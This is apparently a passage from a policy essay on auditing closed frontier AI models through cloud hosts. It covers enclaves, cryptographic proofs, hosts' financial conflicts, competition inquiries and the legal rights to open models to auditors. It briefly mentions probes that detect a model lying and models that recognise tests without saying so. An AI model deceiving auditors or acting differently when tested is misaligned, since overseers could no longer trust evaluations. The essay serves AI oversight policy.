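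Google ran the pilot of its own model on an NVIDIA H100 rather than a TPU, which suggests that TPUs lacked enclave support at the time. Google may have added it since October 2025, so a developer planning an audit on TPUs would have to ask. With Trainium, the most likely approach is to treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave, a method that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe in general terms. AWS designed its Nitro system to keep its staff out of customers' virtual machines, and a Trainium chip attached to a virtual machine would fall inside that boundary. The developer and auditor would then be trusting AWS for the processor's isolation, the AI chip and the building.

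This limits what a host can offer today. If a model normally runs on TPUs or Trainium, the surest way to audit it in an enclave is to move it to NVIDIA chips. The host would then have to adapt and check the model, just as a neutral facility would. Even if the weights have the same hash, the activations may differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently.

### Proofs and encrypted computation

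Cryptography can protect a computation without relying on the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how whoever runs a program can prove that it ran correctly. Checking the proof typically takes far less work than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also hides chosen inputs. A developer could publish a hash of its weights and later prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with those weights had scored 95 per cent on a test. Tampering with the server would not help anyone forge the proof.

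But whoever produces the proof has to do the calculation, so they see both the weights and the test. If the developer produced the proof in the lie-detection audit, it could hide the weights from the auditor, but the auditor would have to show the developer the conversations. If the host produced the proof, it would see both the weights and the conversations.

The other obstacle is speed. *Attestable Audits* describes proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If a proof made the AI chip in that paper's comparison a thousand times slower, the chip would need about five seconds per token, and the audit of 2,000 conversations would take more than a month instead of 50 minutes.

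Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. This would solve the problem of physical access, because a host that opened the server would find only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models require. Faster schemes have the customer's computer do some of the steps, but Li and colleagues recovered weights from services of that kind. Homomorphic encryption also does not prove by itself that the host used the right model, so an auditor would need a separate proof, which would take more computation.

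A host could prove small parts of an audit with less computation. Scoring one reply with a probe takes about 8,000 multiplications, compared with billions for running the model. A proof of that step would show that the host had applied the auditor's probe correctly, but the auditor would still have to trust the host, or an enclave, about where the activations came from.

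## Hosts that build or fund competing models

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs cannot yet keep out a determined host, so developers and auditors have to consider what a host would gain by abusing its position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models while building their own, and all three own shares in developers whose models they sell. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

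### Who owns and pays whom

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its dealings with the cloud companies. The figures below for Amazon and Google come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those for Microsoft come from an earlier version, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Microsoft's share of OpenAI is the figure the two companies announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

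| Host | Its own models | Stakes in developers it hosts | Anthropic's minimum spending with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | 14.6% of Anthropic | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Gemini | 13.4% of Anthropic | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Phi and MAI | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; some shares in Anthropic | $44.9 billion |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Amazon therefore could not use its shares to make Anthropic refuse an audit, but a host can influence an audit that runs on its own servers even without a vote at Anthropic.

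Anthropic also relies on the cloud providers to reach customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that sales through their marketplaces rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025, and made up 44 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The providers bill these customers, deduct a fee and pass on the rest. The fee was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation that 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

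OpenAI has published no comparable filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined commitments to Amazon at $248 billion. If Anthropic's share of the Amazon total is the $110 billion minimum, OpenAI's is about $138 billion. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but Amazon now sells OpenAI's models as well. Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier by this count, is not a significant developer of rival models, but it has a large financial stake in OpenAI's ability to pay.

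An auditor would have trouble compiling a full list of these ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus does not mention the content-delivery company Akamai, for example, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it.

### What hosts have learned from their partners

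A host that builds its own models might use an audit to learn how a rival's model works. The best evidence on what hosts already learn comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in 2024 ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what those documents contained. It makes no finding on whether anyone broke the law, and it often omits company names, so readers usually cannot tell which host did what.

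The documents describe extensive sharing. More than one partnership gave the host access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code, and some let the host test or commercialise it. One host called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another wrote that working with a developer would teach it the "art" of refining such models. At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one host could obtain its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

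Hosts also received commercial information. One host saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for its partner's own service. At least one tracked how often customers used its models compared with those of other developers on its platform, and used the results in business decisions. The FTC staff note that a host may have such data on any developer that sells through it, even one with no investment deal.

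Developers had agreed to most of this sharing in return for money and computing power. The staff warned that hosts could use the information to build competing products, and one company's documents mention the risk of a host "cloning" its partner's research. But the published report describes no case of a host secretly reading a partner's weights or activations, and it covers documents only up to September 2024.

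Under its October 2025 terms with OpenAI, Microsoft kept rights to the architecture and weights of OpenAI's models and to the code that runs them. Microsoft engineers might therefore have been able to study GPT's activations under licence rather than in secret, with no auditor involved.

The documents also suggest that a host could learn more about a rival's methods from people than from activations. A developer's engineer can explain which training method failed and why, whereas activations show only how the finished model runs. On a service such as Bedrock, the host could in principle already record activations, and an audit would add the auditor's interpretation of them. If an auditor found that a probe on layer 40 detected lying, or that a few training examples restored a hidden ability, the host could learn this without doing the research itself.

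Controls on exporting audit results might make it easier for a host to learn about a rival's weaknesses. If the host's employees check every result before it leaves the platform, they will read all the auditor's findings, including any serious fault in the rival's product, and the host's salespeople could use that information. A developer would have reason to ask that its own staff or a neutral party check the results.

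The FTC report had little immediate effect. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

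### Competition inquiries in Britain and the EU

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority first looked at the partnerships as possible mergers. In 2024 it decided that the merger rules did not allow it to investigate Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic, and in 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. These decisions were about jurisdiction and did not establish that a host would be a fair intermediary for audits.

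A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for AWS and Google to compete for customers who use Microsoft's software. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose rules on their conduct.

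In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish them in about a year. The Act forbids gatekeepers from using non-public data that business customers generate or provide on the service to compete with those customers. If this rule applied to a service such as Bedrock, it might stop Amazon from using Anthropic's sales figures or an auditor's results to improve Nova. Regulators would still have to decide whether a model's activations count as data that its developer provides.

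The Commission had already dealt with a similar conflict in Amazon's shop, where Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent traders. In 2020 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon was using traders' private sales data to guide its own retail decisions. Amazon disputed this, but in 2022 it made a binding promise not to use the data that way. The case ended without a final finding against Amazon, and it concerned a different business from AWS. The allegation is still relevant to AI developers, because a host's ordinary commercial use of data it already holds seems a more realistic danger to them than outright theft of a model.

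### Better tools for some audits than others

A host could give auditors faster chips, more complete tools or quicker support for examining one developer's model than for examining another's. Since the big clouds do not appear to sell access to closed models' internals, there is no record of how they would treat different auditors. The available evidence instead concerns how hosts ration computing power.

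One host admitted in 2023 documents, quoted by FTC staff, that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed bursts of computing power but could not commit to long contracts. An auditor is a similar customer because it may need dozens of chips for two weeks and then none for months. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that clouds may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This warning describes a possible risk to investors and does not show that any host has treated Anthropic unfairly.

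A host could put a competitor's model at an unfair disadvantage by allowing it to be audited more thoroughly than the host's own. Suppose Google gave auditors of Claude excellent tools for reading activations but let auditors of Gemini only ask the model questions and read its answers. The auditors would probably find more faults in Claude, and customers comparing the published reports might wrongly conclude that Gemini was safer. For the public, the remedy would be to improve the audit of Gemini, not to weaken the audit of Claude.

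Deliberately poor service would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary technical trouble. If a tool that reads activations runs slowly on a rival's model, the cause may be deliberate neglect, a shortage of chips or a model that is harder to support.

### An interest in the result

At the offer price of $83, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. If an audit revealed a dangerous fault in Claude and the share price fell by 10 per cent, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper and Google about $15 billion. These holdings are large enough to affect the hosts' own accounts. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

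Hosts also earn money from sales. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Google's marketplace, Google keeps about $16 at the 2025 rate. If an audit persuaded that customer to switch to Gemini, Google would take in the whole $100 and pay only for running Gemini. As an investor, Google wants Claude to pass the audit, but it might also be content to see a competing model fail. Outsiders can't tell which interest would prevail, and different departments might well want different results.

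*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. An audit that delayed an important model could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales and, if it missed a target as a result, its funding from Google. Google would keep that money, but its existing Anthropic shares might lose value.

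These concerns are about incentives, and there is no public evidence that a host has pressed an auditor to pass a model it sells or owns shares in. The developer has an even greater interest in a good result. The host's interest would be a problem mainly if the host controlled something the auditor could not check, such as which copy of the model was running.

### When the host made the model

Google was both host and developer in its double-blind pilot. Isaac and colleagues, who work for Google, present the enclave as an addition to contracts and to promises not to record outsiders' test questions, but the evaluators still had to rely partly on Google. The pilot provides no evidence of misconduct. It shows that this conflict of interest has already arisen in a real audit, whereas an investor's bias is so far only a possibility.

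This problem will keep arising, because Google runs Gemini on its own machines and Amazon does the same with Nova. If a rule sent every audit through the model's usual host, an auditor of Gemini would be no more independent of Google than if Google had organised the audit as the developer. Claude and GPT are easier cases because they run on several clouds, so an auditor could repeat part of a test on another host and compare the results. If Claude's activations for the same text differed noticeably between AWS and Google, even after allowing for rounding on different chips, one of the hosts would need to explain the difference.

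### Barriers, enclaves and equal treatment

The simplest safeguard is to separate the host's audit staff from the people who build and sell its models. The audit team would have its own accounts and storage, log every access and report to a different manager. Its members would also have to wait before joining the company's model developers. Rules about people matter because staff remember what they learn. The FTC documents show that embedded engineers carried knowledge between companies, which a locked database would not have prevented. Such barriers are inexpensive and would probably prevent casual misuse. But the same executives oversee both teams, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a product decision relied on information from an audit.

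A secure enclave could hide the auditor's results from most of the host's employees, though current hardware has physical weaknesses. The chip makers whose keys are used to authenticate enclaves also have financial ties to developers. Nvidia and AMD both bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied its public offering. This is a minor worry because a chip maker would take an extraordinary risk by forging an attestation to protect such an investment, but an auditor who uses an enclave may still rely on a company with an interest in the result.

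Security standards may also conflict with what an interpretability audit needs. RAND recommends that an enclave for a highly dangerous model output only the model's reply. Elsiejang1 notes that this would prevent the enclave's code from releasing the weights, the encryption key or intermediate values, which include activations. An audit would need an exception, and someone other than the host would have to decide what it covered. Even with a perfect enclave, the host could still assign too few chips to the audit or be slow to fix its tools.

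A regulator could address that problem with an equal-access duty, requiring the host to give auditors of every model the same tools, quotas and response times. It could check compliance by having auditors run a standard task on each model and record how long it took. Hosts already know how to write such terms because they have demanded equal treatment from developers. One host told colleagues that it wanted a partner's models and updates at the same time as the partner's own service, with the same features, support, regions and prices.

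An equal-access rule would also need a minimum standard, because a host could otherwise comply by refusing everyone access to activations. Models differ in size and design, so identical quotas might be generous for one model and useless for another. A fairer rule would require equal coverage, such as access to every layer's residual stream, and let the amount of computing vary.

The strictest remedy would bar any host that makes its own models from running audits of its rivals' models. Applied today, it would exclude Amazon, Google and Microsoft from auditing Claude, although they are being considered because they host Claude. Google could still host audits of its own model, Gemini, where its interest is greatest, so a consistent ban would have to cover a company's own models too.

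Companies that make no leading models of their own, such as Oracle, could take over some of the work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, mentions Anthropic's deals with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Kahn also lists SpaceXAI among Anthropic's largest suppliers, but SpaceXAI makes the Grok models and would fall under the ban. A company that only rents out machines would not normally run the developer's serving software or know which version customers receive. A broad ban would therefore remove the conflict but also most of the advantages of using a host, leaving something close to a neutral facility on rented hardware.

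### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing has a long history of rules against conflicts of interest. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron. After Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling their audit clients many kinds of consulting, requires the partners in charge to rotate every five years and makes independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits.

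The hosts' conflicts of interest are far larger than Andersen's. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year for ten years, far more than anyone would pay for a few weeks of audit access. However, a host that supplies machines and tools does not sign the audit opinion, so it has fewer opportunities to hide a fault than Andersen had.

The Act had mixed results. The number of American companies correcting their published accounts rose until 2006, perhaps partly because auditors were looking harder, and then fell for several years. Yet PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Companies still pay their own auditors, which may be one reason the problem persists.

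A host that could see an auditor's questions before a test of its own model could prepare for the test, as the audit firm KPMG did for inspections of its audits. KPMG hired a former employee of its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of KPMG's staff then revised their work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. For hosts, strict rules about who may change jobs between auditors and hosts would be as important as encryption.

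A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical change. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

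A similar fund for AI audits could collect fees from developers and hosts and assign auditors at random. Auditors would be freer to report bad news because neither developers nor hosts would choose them. A host could still give them poor tools or read their results, so barriers and equal-access rules would still be necessary. Random assignment would be difficult at first, since few organisations can audit the internals of a very large model.

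### Whether the fear of losing customers is enough

Defenders of cloud providers can reply that these companies already hold competitors' secrets. Netflix runs on AWS although Amazon has its own video service, and banks, retailers and software companies store confidential data with hosts that compete with them in some markets. If customers learned that AWS had copied a rival's model, many would consider leaving, so AWS would risk far more than it could gain. The argument is stronger for Anthropic because Amazon has a stake in it worth more than $100 billion, which stealing Claude would damage.

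This is a good argument that a host would not steal weights. A stolen model might be recognisable, hundreds of engineers could become witnesses, and the developer would have an obvious legal claim. There appears to be no public case of a large cloud company taking a customer's model this way. The argument is weaker for knowledge that can be used without leaving a trace. For example, if a host's researchers heard that a safety method had failed an audit and dropped it from their own plans, no customer would find out.

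Customers also have to be able to leave. Anthropic must pay its three large hosts minimum amounts even if it doesn't use their services, although AIStockWire reports that it may end these contracts if a host commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Proven misuse of an audit might count as a serious breach, depending on the contract's wording. Moving would still be slow. The FTC staff note that Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips would have to rewrite software as well as move its data. OpenAI was apparently still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so.

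Developers can protect themselves without leaving a host altogether. Anthropic does this by keeping its most capable models off Microsoft's machines and spreading its other work across competing clouds. The threat of losing business would deter misuse more if the developer could detect the misuse. A contract for host-run audits could require access logs that the host cannot alter, let the developer's inspectors read them, and set a large penalty for using audit results outside the audit team.

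## Who has the right to open a hosted model to auditors

Access logs and penalties matter only after someone with the right to allow an audit has allowed it. For a closed model, the developer normally holds that right. Owning the machines does not entitle the host to show outsiders what its copy of the model computes. For an open-weight model, the licence already determines whether the host may do this. A regulator can override a developer's refusal in some circumstances, but current laws give it much less power over the host.

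### What the contracts allow

An auditor who opens an account on a service such as Bedrock starts as an ordinary customer, and customer terms for closed models typically forbid reverse engineering. A lawyer could argue that training a probe on a model's activations breaks that rule, even if the auditor does not want the weights.

The agreement between the developer and the host matters more, and it is usually confidential. A host that gave an auditor activations on its own initiative could face claims for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets.

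Developers also sign agreements with the auditors they invite. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, these are typically bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public. A host wanting to offer audits would therefore have few examples to copy. The difficulty is mostly in drafting the contract, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under carefully controlled terms.

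For a host to act with the developer's consent, the contracts would need to cover at least these points:

- The developer allows the host to run named tools on named models and to give the agreed results to the auditor.
- The host agrees to build and maintain the tools, and not to use the results elsewhere in its business.
- The developer and the host both exempt the agreed tests from their bans on reverse engineering.
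- The host exempts the auditor's prompts from routine storage and review, since a classifier might otherwise flag test questions about weapons for the host's staff to read.
- All three agree on who checks results before release, who may redact the report, and what happens if a court demands the auditor's files.

Standard terms would save each auditor from negotiating all this again. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates for audits at the developer's offices, and a host could adapt the idea.

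*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends safe harbours, which protect auditors from legal action over good-faith work if they follow established practices. A safe harbour would help an auditor who feared a lawsuit or a closed account, but it would not require anyone to hand over activations. A developer's promise not to sue would also not bind the host.

### What the laws require

Five laws and codes bear on outside access to the most capable models. All of them place their main duties on the developer.

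| Law or code | What the developer has to do | Outsiders' access to internals | Duty on a company that only hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Give the European Commission access when it asks | Can include weights and the model's running state | None |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Have independent evaluators test the model, with "appropriate" access | Open to interpretation | None |
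| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Not mentioned | None concerning audits |
| California SB 53 | Describe how it uses outside assessors | None required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and reports | None required | None; the definition of a developer excludes hosts |

### The European Commission's power to look inside

The EU gives its regulator the strongest power of the five. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, either to follow up on a developer's insufficient answers to requests for information or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes those requests as the foundation of enforcement, so an evaluation would normally come after them. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the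 Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

That wording left it unclear whether the Commission could read activations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, largely settles this. Access may include the weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which describes reading activations and steering without naming them. Whether it also covers gradients is less certain, because a model does not compute them when it answers a question, but a regulator with the weights could compute them itself.

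The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum speed for the access and ask to see at least everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer may not impose technical limits that "materially impede" a proper evaluation. A strict cap on exports might therefore be unlawful in a Commission audit, even if it is lawful in a voluntary one.

The duty falls on the model's "provider", which in the Act means the developer, not the cloud company. Yet the access may include "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. Anthropic cannot enter the AWS account that holds Claude on Bedrock, so the Commission could order Anthropic to give access that only AWS can give. Anthropic might offer its own machines instead, which would probably be enough for studying Claude itself but not for checking what Bedrock's customers receive. This problem does not arise when Google hosts Gemini, because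 Google is also the provider and has to comply.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, so that the company under examination does not learn the tests. But a developer would want its host to keep those logs to detect theft of the model's weights. The rule applies only to the provider, so AWS could presumably keep its own records.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts do not automatically disqualify them. METR and Apollo Research have worked with several developers, so the most experienced evaluators may also have the most contracts for the Commission to consider. Read literally, the rule also covers an evaluator that rents servers from Amazon or Google, since both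 develop models.

### What counts as appropriate access

Article 92 is a power for exceptional cases. Routine testing is covered by the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Its Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code calls for "appropriate" access, a word that can support both an auditor who wants activations and a developer who would rather not provide them.

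Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed reading of the Code's three standards, comparing each with what companies and researchers were doing in January 2026. They equate "best practice", meaning the techniques that developers generally accept as the best, with black-box access. "The state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, and they place grey-box access there because developers had already given outsiders some of it. They classify full white-box access as "more innovative" because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

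If they are right, a signatory can refuse to provide activations and still offer the minimum access the Code requires. But they warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. They also relied on public information, so companies may have given evaluators more access than the paper assumes.

If a standard is based on what developers already do, they can keep it low by all refusing the same thing. The Code does not always follow existing practice. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, much longer than evaluators have often had. If the state of the art includes research, white-box access arguably already belongs there, because researchers routinely use it on open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues' classification depends on treating closed models as a separate case, which is defensible because giving outsiders access to secret weights carries a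 risk that research on public weights does not.

Access could instead depend on the question the auditor is trying to answer. AEF-1, a private standard for outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues quote, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Under that standard, an auditor investigating whether a model recognises tests without saying so would have a good claim to activations, but one measuring how often it gives wrong medical advice would not. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends access to internals in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. This seems a better test than novelty because the value of internal access varies so much between questions. But neither document is an official interpretation of the Code.

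Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to embed evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. If embedded evaluators start using the developers' own interpretability tools, access to activations could become accepted practice without a change to the Code's wording.

A cloud company that signs the Code makes promises only about its own models, so the Code doesn't help an auditor who asks the company for access to a model it hosts for someone else.

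### Illinois, California and New York

The three American laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so even a highly capable model trained with fewer falls outside them.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for "an independent audit of compliance", so the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to test the model.

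The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for that task, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not mention activations or gradients. If a developer's framework promises to check each new model for deception with probes, the auditor could reasonably demand the results, and perhaps a demonstration, but would have a weaker case for running new probes. The developer may also require the auditor to read everything at the developer's offices and may restrict note-taking, which makes an audit there more likely than one through a cloud.

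The sentence that grants access does not specify who must provide it. An auditor might argue that it covers the host's records too, but the penalties for breaking the audit rules apply only to large developers. They reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. If AWS turned an auditor away, the auditor would have no remedy under the Act.

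A separate provision allows fines of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer has the duty to file, but if it failed to do so, "any person" might include a cloud company hosting the model. The provision does not address opening the model to auditors.

The Act also prevents a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so neither could audit it, but either could still supply the machines an independent auditor uses.

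California's law does not require audits. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that it had used none. An analysis from the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow.

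New York also dropped an audit requirement before finalizing its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The RAISE Act is the clearest of the five about hosts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies do not count as frontier developers if they only "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on top of" other companies' models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules. That office would struggle to impose duties on companies the law excludes.

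Audits may yet return in New York, where a bill from May 2026 would require third-party checks of developers' compliance (Smith Moses, 2026). The bill was still in committee in July. Illinois's experience suggests that such a bill can attract broad support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

California and Illinois remove one small obstacle by not treating giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation as "deploying" it. A developer can therefore let an auditor in without first publishing the report that a release would require.

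### One request for activations

Suppose an auditor asks AWS for the layer-40 activations of a Claude model on Bedrock, to train the lie-detection probe described earlier. If everything depends on consent, the request could fail at any of these points:

1. AWS receives the request and can refuse it without giving a reason, because no law requires it to offer such a service.
2. AWS asks Anthropic, which can also refuse. It could instead agree to an older model, or to probe scores in place of activations.
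3. The auditor reads the proposed terms and can walk away, for example if Anthropic demands a broad right to redact the report.
4. AWS has to add the export function to its serving software. Anthropic cannot do this for it, so AWS can still stop the project by giving it low priority.
5. Whoever checks the results can hold them back. If the contract gives Anthropic this job, the company under audit has a second veto.

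A regulator's order would change who can refuse, but the auditor could not obtain one just by asking. The AI Office would need one of the grounds in Article 92 and would have to consult the board of member-state representatives. It might first hold a "structured dialogue" with Anthropic about the company's own tests and decide that the answers were enough. If it went ahead, the Commission would have to appoint the auditor as its expert. Anthropic could object to the choice, but the Commission would decide.

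Next, the Commission would send Anthropic a decision specifying the activations, the tools and a deadline. Anthropic could ask for more time or challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If it simply refused, it would risk a fine. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission could keep the model off the European market while it investigated, if it had preliminary evidence of an infringement.

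The Commission would address its decision to Anthropic, and Article 92 gives it no power to order a company that only hosts the model, such as AWS, to build an export function. AWS could therefore decline to help unless its contract with Anthropic said otherwise. If it declined, Anthropic would have to run the same weights on software it controls, such as the Claude Platform on AWS or its own infrastructure, and provide the activations from there. The auditor would get the data without using the cloud host as the channel, but would still need AWS's cooperation to confirm that Bedrock's customers were using the same model.

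Once access was working, Anthropic could no longer withhold results just because it disliked them. The expert would have to protect Anthropic's secrets and would answer to the Commission, which might not publish the findings.

In Illinois, the auditor would have no comparable route. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer does not have an audit done, but the Act has no procedure for ordering a developer or a host to export activations.

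A developer that sells in Europe therefore has a reason to arrange its hosts' cooperation in advance. It could add a clause to each cloud contract requiring the host to help whenever a regulator orders access, and to keep the necessary tools ready. The developer could then allow voluntary audits with the same tools at little extra cost.
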